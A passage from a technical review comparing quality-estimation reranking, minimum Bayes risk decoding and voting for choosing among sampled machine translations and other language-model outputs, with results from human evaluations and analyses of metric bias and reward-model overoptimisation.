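| MetricX | Human reference | 60.5% | 54.4% |

The pseudo-references gave most of the benefit of a human reference by this measure, which is relevant to reranking because it compares translations of the same segment. CometKiwi did better on one other measure, linear correlation with human ratings for Chinese–English segments (0.509 against 0.452).

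Using 64 pseudo-references instead of 256 made almost no difference. Replacing MetricX with BLEURT lowered the English–German figure from 59.8% to 57.8%. Sampling from PaLM 2, a large language model, instead of the specialised translation model lowered it to 57.7%, although PaLM 2 was better for ranking whole systems.

If the pseudo-references come from the model that produced the candidates, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is ordinary MBR decoding. A separate model could protect against the first model's misreadings, because it may not share them. But Naskar and colleagues advise using a translation system that is better than the ones under evaluation, and a team with such a system would often get better results by using its candidates too. The earlier experiment that mixed two models' pools supports this, since the larger model helped more as a source of candidates than as a source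 of pseudo-references.

The researchers also warn that any bias in the utility carries over to the new metric. They report only the metric's agreement with human ratings, not its resistance to exploits. According to *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, the 2023 contest included sets of translations with specific kinds of error. Those sets would be a better basis for judging resistance to exploits than an overall correlation.

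"Reference-free" therefore means only that a metric works without a human reference. CometKiwi and the MBR-based metric are both reference-free. CometKiwi might overrate a sentence like E, but the MBR-based metric would compare it with 256 pseudo-references, none of which it would resemble. A team that uses a reference-free metric as a filter needs to know whether its scores depend on other translations. If they do, the filter can reject isolated exploits, but it may also remove a correct candidate that disagrees with most of the samples.

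*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies MBR decoding to the error marks produced by a reference-free metric, rather than to translations. The metric generates several possible sets of marks for one translation and keeps the set most similar to the others. This made it more accurate at locating errors. The comparison can discard an unusual set of marks, but if the model overlooks the same error every time, every set will omit it. The researchers then trained a model to produce the selected marks directly, so the final metric makes no comparisons when it runs.

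## What automatic scores and human judges found

Automatic scores cannot show whether QE reranking or MBR decoding works better, because a metric tends to overrate translations selected with it, and related metrics often share the bias. A few studies have used human judges instead, and their results depend heavily on the selection metrics and the quality of the translation model.

### How selection distorts automatic scores

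Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. They sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation, and applied MBR decoding with four different utilities. These are the scores for English to Chinese:

| Method | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX error | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
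| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 | 42.99 |

With COMET as the utility, the translations scored better on COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX but worse on BLEURT and chrF. The usual rule for interpreting COMET gains does not apply here, because it comes from systems that did not use COMET to choose their output. Under that rule, a rise of more than one point means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time.

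The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT was unusual. In the other three language pairs tested, all the neural metrics agreed. Their agreement may reflect shared biases, because most neural metrics have similar designs and training data.

For an example of undistorted improvement, Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When they kept the smaller model and added MBR decoding with COMET, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of segments, and in about a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Segments with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also made COMET scores higher than the chrF scores would predict, though the gap was smaller.

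Language models used as judges have the same problem. Selecting Chinese–English translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the judge's own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

The distortion also affected the 2024 WMT contest, where the Tower team's entry used MBR decoding with COMET. The entry ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but the human ratings did not confirm that result.

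#### Correcting the scores with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings:

1. Collect translations that no metric helped to choose, such as the greedy output of the same model.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a random forest, a model that averages many small decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the other scores.
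4. Score the MBR translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

Suppose greedy translations with a MetricX error of 1.3 and a chrF score of 40 usually get a COMET score of 86. If an MBR translation has the same MetricX and chrF scores but a COMET score of 89, MintAdjust gives it a score of about 86.

The researchers tested the method on the 2024 contest, comparing the Tower entry with each of the other systems. They measured soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, one statistical test on the human ratings and another on the metric's scores each give a p-value for the claim that the first system is better. The metric then earns

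1 − |p_human − p_metric|

and the final figure is the average over all pairs. A metric does well if it ranks the systems as people do and is about as certain of the ranking.

MintAdjust scored 0.8278, almost the same as uncorrected COMET's 0.8277. Its advantage was clearer when only the strongest systems were compared, at 0.6846 to COMET's 0.6775. MetricX, a different metric, scored lower than both, with 0.8219 overall and 0.6522 among the strongest systems. A version of MintAdjust that learned from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.8656, but this figure may be too high because it was the best of many versions tried on the same contest data.

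The correction removes only the part of a COMET score that the other metrics do not support. If an exploit also gets high scores from all of those metrics, MintAdjust predicts a high COMET score. MintAdjust is therefore better for comparing finished systems than for finding individual bad translations.

#### Errors in the human references

A translation's chrF score can drop even when the translation has not got worse, because the human reference may contain errors. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the WMT contests that used MQM. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair and year.

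The 2024 English–German data contains two human translations of each segment. Kim and colleagues took 288 segments in which raters found no error in the second translation, and scored that translation against the first. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the first translation was also free of errors and 52.2 where it was not. CometKiwi, which uses no reference, also gave lower scores where the first translation had errors, so some of this gap comes from harder sentences.

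They also damaged references on purpose and checked whether each metric then gave the translation a lower score. The metrics caught most kinds of damage but often missed swapped names. xCOMET scored the translation higher against the reference with wrong names in 27% of cases, and MetricX-24 did so in 23%. When only one or a few names had changed, the rates rose to 38% and 30%. Swapped names also reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems.

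The exact rates may be unreliable. chrF rose by 43 points on average when the names changed, although a wrong name in the reference should lower its overlap with a correct translation. A rise this large suggests that the altered references were also closer to the translations in their general wording. If so, the test measured more than the effect of the names, and the rates for xCOMET and MetricX may be too high. The result still fits Amrhein and Sennrich's finding that COMET penalises wrong names too little.

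Errors in references matter less when people judge the translations, because MQM raters compare each one with the source.

### The first human comparisons

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared the selectors on four datasets in 2022. Two used large translation models that had won an earlier WMT contest. The other two used small models trained on a little over 200,000 sentence pairs each. Annotators rated translations from 1 to 5 on all four datasets, and experts marked MQM errors for the two with large models. The QE model was COMET-QE, an early version of COMET that works without a reference, and the utility for MBR decoding was COMET. Higher is better in every column:

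| Method | MQM, English–German | MQM, English–Russian | Rating, English–German, large model | Rating, English–Russian, large model | Rating, English–German, small model | Rating, English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 97.04 | 99.30 | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Beam search | 95.66 | 79.78 | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| QE reranking with COMET-QE | 93.47 | 76.25 | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
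| QE reranking with a tuned mix | 96.20 | 85.97 | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 94.38 | 83.65 | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Two-stage pipeline | 95.44 | 86.78 | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone came last among the machine translations in every column. It also produced the highest number of serious errors. For English to Russian, the experts marked 80 critical errors in its output, compared with 49 for beam search and 40 for MBR decoding. Yet its COMET scores were higher than those of beam search on all four datasets, so someone evaluating with COMET alone would have concluded that it was better than beam search.

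MBR decoding did better than COMET-QE reranking throughout, but it scored lower than beam search on both human measures for English to German with the large model.

The tuned mix is the weighted sum of QE scores and model probability that this study's two-stage pipeline uses as its filter. It had better MQM scores than MBR decoding in both language pairs. On the 1–5 scale, it scored higher on two datasets, the same on one and 0.01 lower on the other. These results are therefore evidence against relying on one early QE model, but not against choosing translations without comparing them with other samples.

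Adding MBR decoding after the tuned mix improved the results for Russian and French but worsened them for German with both models. Only some of these differences are reliable. On MQM, the tuned mix and the pipeline were significantly better than beam search for Russian, but no method was significantly better for German.

The comparison was also unequal because the rerankers chose from 200 candidates, while MBR decoding chose from only 50, to limit computation. The larger pool could have helped or hurt the rerankers.

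#### BLEURT against COMET-QE

In their study of neural utilities, Freitag and colleagues first compared MBR decoding with beam search. Using the newer version of BLEURT as the utility cut the MQM error score, where lower is better, from 2.030 to 1.661 for English to German and from 0.345 to 0.272 for German to English. Only the English to German improvement was statistically significant. For the same direction, chrF raised the score to 2.139, and YiSi, which compares word vectors, raised it to 2.445.

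They then used two versions of COMET-QE to rerank the same pools of 1,000 English–German samples. Three professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6, with higher being better:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 4.67 |
| Beam search | 4.47 |
| QE reranking, COMET-QE from 2020 | 4.05 |
| QE reranking, COMET-QE from 2021 | 3.44 |

Both QE models had ranked among the best in the WMT metrics contests of their years, but they gave worse translations than beam search. Some of their selections contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues point out that ancestral sampling had put unrelated sentences in the pools, and that QE reranking lacks the "safety mechanism" of comparing the samples with one another.

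This is the clearest human evidence that agreement among samples blocks exploits, but it does not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the metric chosen. BLEURT and COMET-QE are designed differently, and the newer BLEURT's extra training on random sentence pairs may have made it better at scoring unrelated text.

### Reranking with a stronger QE model

A year later, QE reranking did beat beam search in a human evaluation. Finkelstein and colleagues used the reference-free version of MetricX to choose among 256 English–German candidates. Professional translators gave the selected translations an MQM error score of 1.289, compared with 1.422 for beam search. The difference of 0.133 equals about one minor error every seven or eight segments.

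At least two things had changed since the BLEURT study. The QE model was newer, and the candidates came from epsilon sampling, which probably left fewer unrelated sentences in the pools. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

The translators' ratings also cannot show whether QE reranking or MBR decoding is better, because the translators did not rate MBR output. The two methods scored almost the same on the 2020 version of COMET, an automatic metric, with 59.21 for QE reranking and 59.35 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. Even this small difference is suspect, because BLEURT and that version of COMET were trained on the same human ratings.

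Finkelstein and colleagues then trained translation models on the selected outputs. When the candidates came from the model being trained, QE selections usually worked at least as well as MBR selections. When they came from PaLM 2, a much larger language model, MBR selections worked better, with a COMET score of 63.51 against 62.34 for QE. The researchers suggest that a stronger model's samples are close enough to human translations to serve as good references. Human judges also found that training on QE selections improved a model that had already learned from human translations. Its score, where lower is better, went from 1.183 to 1.099 with selections from its own output, and to 1.085 with selections from PaLM 2.

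### The largest human comparison

Kovacs and colleagues compared more selectors than the earlier studies and used a much stronger translator, Gemini 1.0 Pro, generating 128 translations of each segment by epsilon sampling. The human evaluation covered 400 segments in each of six language pairs. The same rater marked MQM errors in every translation of a given segment, so a strict rater could not put one selector at a disadvantage. Raters saw the German and Chinese segments in their document context and the other segments without it.

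The main comparison used MetricX as the utility for MBR decoding and its reference-free version, MetricX-QE, for reranking. The researchers also tested two kinds of two-stage pipeline, both of which kept 32 candidates. One used the MetricX family for both stages. The other used MetricX-QE as the filter, with a second QE model for the two African languages, and combined several metrics in the MBR stage, including MetricX, COMET, BLEURT and YiSi. A one-step ensemble instead ranked all 128 candidates by many metrics, including QE models, and chose the one with the best average rank. These are the MQM error scores, where lower is better:

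| Language pair | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | Reranking with MetricX-QE | Two-stage, MetricX only | Two-stage, many metrics | One-step ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 2.13 | 1.69 | 1.89 |
| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.81 | 2.55 | 2.49 |
| English–Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
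| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.84 | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| Overall | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Neither QE reranking nor MBR decoding with MetricX improved on greedy decoding overall. Greedy decoding scored 1.52, where lower is better. QE reranking raised the score to 1.77, a statistically significant increase, and MBR decoding raised it to 1.59, which was not significant.

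#### Where the overall gap came from

QE reranking was slightly better than MBR decoding in four of the six language pairs, but MBR decoding was better in the overall row. Nearly all of the overall gap came from Malayalam, where QE reranking was worse by 0.90. Across the other five pairs, weighted equally, MBR decoding averaged 1.68 and QE reranking averaged 1.69.

The researchers did not report a significance test for the difference of 0.18 between the two selectors. The difference of 0.25 between greedy decoding and QE reranking had a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01. If the two differences have similar standard errors, the p-value for the 0.18 difference would be roughly between 0.02 and 0.06, so the overall gap between the selectors is uncertain.

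A shortage of training data may not explain the poor QE result for Malayalam, because Swahili and Hausa also have little data and QE reranking did slightly better there. MBR decoding also did poorly for Malayalam when it used IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages. Its error score was 2.29, significantly worse than that of greedy decoding.

The study contains four more comparisons in which both selectors used metrics from the same family:

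| Language pair | MBR decoding | QE reranking |
|---|---|---|
| English–Swahili | AfriCOMET: 0.97 | AfriCOMET-QE: 1.44 |
| English–Hausa | AfriCOMET: 1.17 | AfriCOMET-QE: 1.29 |
| English–German | xCOMET: 2.74 | CometKiwi: 2.96 |
| Chinese–English | xCOMET: 3.04 | CometKiwi: 2.98 |

Each selector won five of the ten comparisons, but QE reranking won by an average of 0.08 and MBR decoding by an average of 0.42. This pattern is consistent with QE reranking usually choosing translations about as good as those chosen by MBR decoding, but sometimes choosing much worse ones. Ten comparisons that share many of the same segments are too few to establish this, and the Malayalam result has a large effect on the average.

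#### Accuracy got worse

The MQM categories show what selection changed. The scores in each column add up to the overall score, apart from rounding:

| Error type | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | Reranking with MetricX-QE | Two-stage, many metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Other, such as style and terminology | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

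Both MetricX selectors reduced style and terminology errors but added more accuracy errors. The increase was largest for Chinese to English, where the accuracy error score rose from 1.72 to 2.57 with MBR decoding and 2.54 with QE reranking. The invented claim about stock in the "not yet" example comes from this language pair.

Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the cause is hallucinations shared by many pseudo-references, as in that example. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell by about as much with MetricX-QE, which uses the source. xCOMET also uses the source, and it worsened the Chinese–English accuracy score to 2.44. A bias toward fluent text in all these metrics would explain the results better. However, QE reranking improved accuracy for Swahili, from 0.58 to 0.44, and for Hausa, from 0.50 to 0.44.

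No automatic metric in the study can simply replace human evaluation. Human judges ranked MetricX-QE reranking below greedy decoding, but the metrics disagreed with one another. Averaged over 14 language pairs, reranking scored higher than greedy decoding on MetricX, xCOMET and three versions of CometKiwi, but lower on BLEURT, COMET and chrF. The pipeline with many metrics also scored lower than greedy decoding on chrF (55.1 against 57.2), although the judges found it much better than greedy decoding.

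#### Several metrics worked better than one

The pipeline with many metrics and the one-step ensemble both scored 1.27, significantly better than greedy decoding. The pipeline that used only the MetricX family scored 1.53, about the same as greedy decoding. Filtering first made no difference to the ensemble's overall score, so the gain came from the extra metrics.

For the four language pairs without an African language, the two pipelines used the same filter, MetricX-QE, and differed only in the MBR utility. Adding metrics to that utility cut the error score from 2.13 to 1.69 for German and from 1.84 to 1.39 for Malayalam. MetricX-QE can therefore be a useful filter for Malayalam, even though it was a poor final selector.

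Similarly, in *Quality-Aware Decoding*, reranking with one QE model lowered quality, but reranking with a tuned mix of four QE models and the translation model's probability raised it on every dataset. A candidate that one metric overrates rarely has the best average over several, unless they share the same weakness.

### How much the studies say about the selectors

All of these experiments change the metric along with the selection method, because QE reranking and MBR decoding need different kinds of metric. Using metrics from the same family reduces this difference but does not remove it. When MBR decoding with MetricX beats reranking with MetricX-QE, the cause may be agreement among samples, or it may be that comparing two sentences in the same language is easier than comparing a translation with its source.

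Kovacs and colleagues also measured how well each score matched the human ratings. They calculated MBR scores for the translations that the raters had marked, using the 128 samples as pseudo-references. The MBR score had a higher rank correlation with the ratings than the QE score from the same family in 21 of 24 comparisons. MetricX even worked better with pseudo-references than with the human reference in five of six language pairs.

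MBR decoding looks better by these correlations than by the ratings of the selected translations. Both results can be right, because a selector uses only the top of its ranking, and a score can order most translations well but still rank an exploit first. The correlations are also low, between 0.03 and 0.34, and mainly cover translations that some selector had already chosen rather than all 128 samples.

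#### The effect of better translation models

Selection helped more in the older studies, perhaps because the translations had more room to improve. In the BLEURT study, the English–German human translation had an error score of 0.388, compared with 2.030 for beam search. With Gemini, the human reference for the same language pair scored 2.52, compared with 2.22 for greedy decoding. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, but the human translation had a lower error score than the machine translation only in the BLEURT study.

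Kovacs and colleagues suspect that earlier gains came mostly from better fluency and style. Modern language models already write fluently, so selection has less to improve, while the metric's biases can still do harm. The error counts from Freitag and colleagues partly support this. These are major errors in the English–German translations:

| Error category | Beam search | MBR with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
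| Terminology unsuited to the context | 151 | 98 |
| Mistranslation | 70 | 58 |
| Awkward style | 66 | 46 |
| Omission | 18 | 7 |

Most of the reduction in errors was in terminology and style, as the explanation predicts. But mistranslations and omissions also fell, so in this case selecting with one metric improved accuracy too.

The results may differ because the translation models changed, but the studies also used different metrics, test sets and sampling methods. Applying one selector to a weak and a strong translation model on the same sentences would test the model's effect directly. The domain of the text seems less important. Kovacs and colleagues looked at news, user reviews, social media posts, manuals and speech separately and found no clear effect.

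Most of the statistical tests compare a selector with beam search or greedy decoding. They can show that a method is worth using, but if one method differs significantly from the baseline and another doesn't, the two may not differ significantly from each other. Small error scores also need more than one rater per segment. Kovacs and colleagues had the budget for only one, and a second might have marked different errors.

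### Human evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work seems to include few direct human comparisons of the two selectors. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* reports that automatic scores rose as the pool grew, but acknowledges that it could not measure the extent of overfitting without a human evaluation. The WMT contests collect human ratings of systems that use reranking, but those systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the selector.

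*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (October 2026) reports that round-robin voting, which compares candidates directly with one another, correlates much better with human judgments than standard quality-aware decoding methods do. This makes direct comparison a promising alternative to both QE reranking and ordinary MBR decoding. But the Gemini study shows that a better correlation does not guarantee better output, so human judges would still need to rate the translations that each method ranks first.

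## The same choice for other language-model outputs

A language model can also sample many answers to a maths problem or a request for advice, and a system then has to keep one of them. Each selector used in translation has a counterpart:

| In translation | For other outputs |
|---|---|
| QE reranking | Best-of-N: keep the answer that a reward model, or a judge without a reference, scores highest |
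| MBR decoding | Majority voting, or MBR decoding with a judge that compares answers |
| Two-stage pipeline | Majority voting among the top-scored answers |

Here is an invented example. A coat costs €60 after a 25% discount, and the question asks for the original price. The correct answer is €80, but it is a common mistake to add 25% to €60 and get €75. A model gives these ten answers:

| Final answer | Samples | Reward scores |
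|---|---|---|
| €75 | 5 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 |
| €80 | 3 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 |
| €240 | 1 | 0.90 |
| €45 | 1 | 0.20 |

Best-of-N returns €240, an answer that exploits the scorer, and majority voting returns €75. A vote among the five top-scored answers returns €80, which gets three of the five votes.

Weighted voting also returns €80. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) defines this method as adding up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and picking the answer with the highest total. The totals here are 2.25 for €80, 1.90 for €75 and 0.90 for €240.

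### Majority voting as MBR decoding

Majority voting is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 if two samples have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. If c(a) of the N samples give the answer a, each of those samples has an average utility of c(a)/N, so MBR decoding picks the most frequent answer. In the coat example, the averages are 0.5 for €75 and 0.3 for €80. Weighted voting is the same calculation with each pseudo-reference weighted by its reward score.

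Tomov and colleagues prove this equivalence and show that the lowest possible expected error is 1 minus the winner's share, or 50% in the example. This estimate is based only on the model's own distribution, so it would be zero if all ten samples had given the wrong answer, €75.

Exact matching of whole translations leads to choosing the most probable string. Comparing only final answers avoids this problem, because voting adds together the probabilities of differently worded solutions that reach the same answer, such as €80.

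Exact matching also treats different numbers as different answers, whereas COMET barely penalises a wrong date. In the parcel example, a vote on the date would give three votes to 14 May and one to 15 May. Voting works only if a program can extract the answer and most of the samples that give one are right.

### One judge with and without sampled references

*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested both selectors with the same judge, so the choice of metric affects its comparison much less than it affects those in the translation studies. The main judge, Prometheus-2-7B, is a language model that rates an answer from 1 to 5, given the instruction, the answer and, optionally, a reference answer.

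They sampled 30 answers per instruction from each of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Best-of-N used the judge without a reference. MBR decoding used the other sampled answers as references and averaged the ratings. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then evaluated the selected answers on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions and measures how often an answer beats one from GPT-4, with a correction for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10. These are the average changes compared with greedy decoding:

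| Selector | AlpacaEval win rate (points) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| MBR with ROUGE, a word-overlap metric | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with sentence-embedding similarity | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Longest answer | −3.51 | −0.04 |

Using sampled outputs as references doubled the gain from the same judge. Choosing outputs by simple word overlap with the other samples did nearly as well as best-of-N with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which suggests that agreement is informative even when the metric uses no information about the task.

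The result held for other judges. Wu and colleagues tested six on MT-Bench, and MBR decoding beat best-of-N in all 30 pairings of judge and Llama model. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, for example, the average gain was 0.41 for MBR decoding and 0.06 for best-of-N.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Wu and colleagues suggest that a judge may be more accurate when it has a reference to compare with, or that averaging over many references may smooth out its mistakes. They do not test which explanation is right.

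The rating scale is another possible cause. Prometheus gives whole numbers from 1 to 5, so with 30 candidates best-of-N must often choose arbitrarily among several with the top rating. MBR decoding averages 30 ratings for each candidate, which gives a much finer scale. It also made about 900 judge calls per instruction, compared with 30 for best-of-N.

A fairer test would call the reference-free judge 30 times for each candidate and average the ratings. This would break most ties but not remove the judge's consistent errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) makes the same point about verifiers, models that estimate whether an answer is correct. It notes that repeated calls on one candidate are not independent, and that a majority vote among them amplifies whatever most calls favour.

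*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested a judge that decided whether outputs from coding tasks met a list of yes-or-no criteria. On the 19.8% of criteria where single calls were usually wrong, majority voting lowered accuracy from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was inevitable because the researchers had used the same nine runs to identify these criteria, but any judge that is wrong more than half the time gets worse with voting.

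MBR decoding with Prometheus has the same weakness as MBR decoding with COMET. The judge takes the instruction as input in every comparison, so it can overrate one answer against all 30 references.

A better scorer can also close the gap. Best-of-N with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that gives continuous scores, gained 0.34 on MT-Bench. This is slightly more than MBR decoding gained with Prometheus-2-7B (0.28), but less than it gained with the strongest judges. Starling-RM cannot use references, so there is no matching MBR result.

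The evidence from human judges is limited. Four volunteers compared the selected answers from Llama-2-70B with greedy ones on 60 instructions per selector. MBR decoding won 18 comparisons and lost 10, best-of-N won 13 and lost 11, and the rest were draws. If people had no preference, a gap at least as large as MBR decoding's would still occur about 18% of the time.

### Scores that fail in large pools

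The risk of searching too hard for a high score was already clear in early work on maths problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level problems, and trained a verifier in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem and label each one by whether its final answer is correct.
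3. Train a second model to predict these labels.

The labels were imperfect because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Even so, choosing the best of 100 solutions with the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until the pool reached 400 solutions, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The same selection effect harms QE reranking.

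They then chose the final answer by a vote among the top-scored solutions, which improved accuracy further. The best number to include was 3 to 5 from a pool of 100, and about 30 from a pool of 3,200. The filter therefore kept only 1% to 5% of the pool, whereas the translation pipelines that Kovacs and colleagues tested with human raters kept 25%. A strict filter makes sense when most samples are wrong, as they often were with these models.

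#### Adding agreement to the reward

A system can also combine the two signals in one score. Jinnai and colleagues add each answer's average similarity to the other samples to its reward:

y* = argmaxᵢ [ R(x, yᵢ) + β × (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ) ]

With β = 0 the method is best-of-N, and as β grows it approaches MBR decoding. The utility is the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings, which takes little time to compute. For 128 answers, generation took 134 seconds, while computing the rewards took 0.1 seconds and computing the similarities took 2 seconds.

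The researchers tested three reward models on instructions that called for helpful or harmless answers, and graded the results with a stronger reward model, Eurus. The three models' rankings of the answers correlated with Eurus's at only 0.32 to 0.40. The combined score beat both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings.

Agreement among samples helped more when the reward model used for selection was less accurate. When that model's scores correlated fairly closely (0.66) with those of the reward model used for grading, the best β was close to zero and agreement added little or nothing. When the correlation was 0.20 or 0.29, the best values of β were between 0.1 and 1.

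A team has to tune β for each reward model, although tuning on as few as ten examples was enough to beat best-of-N. For one of the three reward models, the tuned value on every dataset was 20, the highest tried, so a higher value might have worked better.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting succeeds only when the correct answer is the most common one among the samples. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that voting returns the correct answer falls to zero as the number of samples grows. A good scorer can still find the correct answer if at least one sample contains it.

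Suppose that 5% of a model's samples are correct and 40% share the same wrong answer. A pool of 32 contains at least one correct sample 81% of the time. Let a verifier accept 90% of correct samples and a small share of wrong ones, and let the system return an accepted sample at random. The chances of a correct output are then:

| Selector | Chance of a correct output |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | below 0.5% |
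| One random sample | 5% |
| Verifier that accepts 5% of wrong samples | 46% |
| Verifier that accepts 1% of wrong samples | 69% |
| Perfect verifier | 81% |

The figure for voting comes from a bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025). The verifier's false acceptances also limit the chance of a correct output, however many samples the system draws. The limit is 49% if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong samples and 83% if it accepts 1%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* describes the same pattern in general, in which false acceptances have little effect when the pool is small but eventually stop a larger pool from improving the result.

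A vote among the accepted samples can exceed this ceiling. With the 5% verifier, accepted correct samples make up 4.5% of all samples and accepted copies of the common wrong answer make up 2%, so in a large enough pool the correct answer wins almost every time. But this fails if the verifier accepts that wrong answer more than about 11% of the time, which is plausible because a common mistake may also be hard for the verifier to detect.

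*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) found this division in practice. It compared a verifier with majority voting over 32 samples, using only problems where the samples included both correct and incorrect answers. On 472 GSM8K problems, overall accuracy was 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for voting. Voting was almost perfect when most samples were correct, and the verifier was slightly worse on those problems but better when correct samples were in the minority. Two selectors can therefore have similar average accuracy on a benchmark and still differ greatly on some of its problems.

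Votes can also come from different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares a vote among several independently trained models with a vote among the same number of samples from one model. The advantage it predicts for using several models depends on them making different mistakes. If they all learned the same mistake, their vote would fail in the same way as a vote among one model's samples.

### Which selector wins under an imperfect reward model

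In a large pool, each selector returns the correct answer under a different condition:

| Selector | Condition |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | The correct answer is more common than any wrong answer |
| Weighted voting | Its frequency times its average score is higher than that of any wrong answer |
| Best-of-N | Its highest scores exceed those of every wrong answer |

The last condition depends on extreme scores rather than averages. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) therefore analyses best-of-N by treating the score distributions of correct and wrong answers separately. A reward model can score correct answers much higher on average and still fail if a few wrong answers get the highest scores.

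*Majority of the Bests* (2025) studies the effect of errors in the reward. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus random noise from an exponential distribution. The paper's own method draws many subsets of the pool, applies best-of-N to each and returns the answer that wins most often. Its noise model implies these chances of a correct output when the pool and the subsets are very large:

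| Correct answer's share | Most common wrong answer's share | Average noise | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 1 | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.25 | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 1 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 4 | 0% | 24% | 0% |

Voting works better in the first row, and best-of-N works better in the others. The combined method does best until the noise hides nearly all the information in the reward. The model assumes the noise is independent across samples, so it leaves out the case where a reward model consistently overrates one wrong answer.

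Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that, in the worst case, both voting and weighted voting can fail even with a perfect reward model. Weighted voting multiplies each answer's reward by its share of the samples. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a share of 10%, it scores 0.10 and loses to a partly correct answer with a reward of 0.5 and a share of 25%, which scores 0.125.

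Best-of-N fails for a different reason, because a larger pool is more likely to include an output that the reward model badly overrates. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the language model's outputs. This error can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong about a rare output. For example, if one sample in 400 is worthless but gets a reward of 1, and all other rewards are exact, ε is only 0.05, yet a pool of 400 will usually contain such a sample. Once the pool of N samples is large enough to contain the correct answer, the worst-case loss grows roughly as ε√N.

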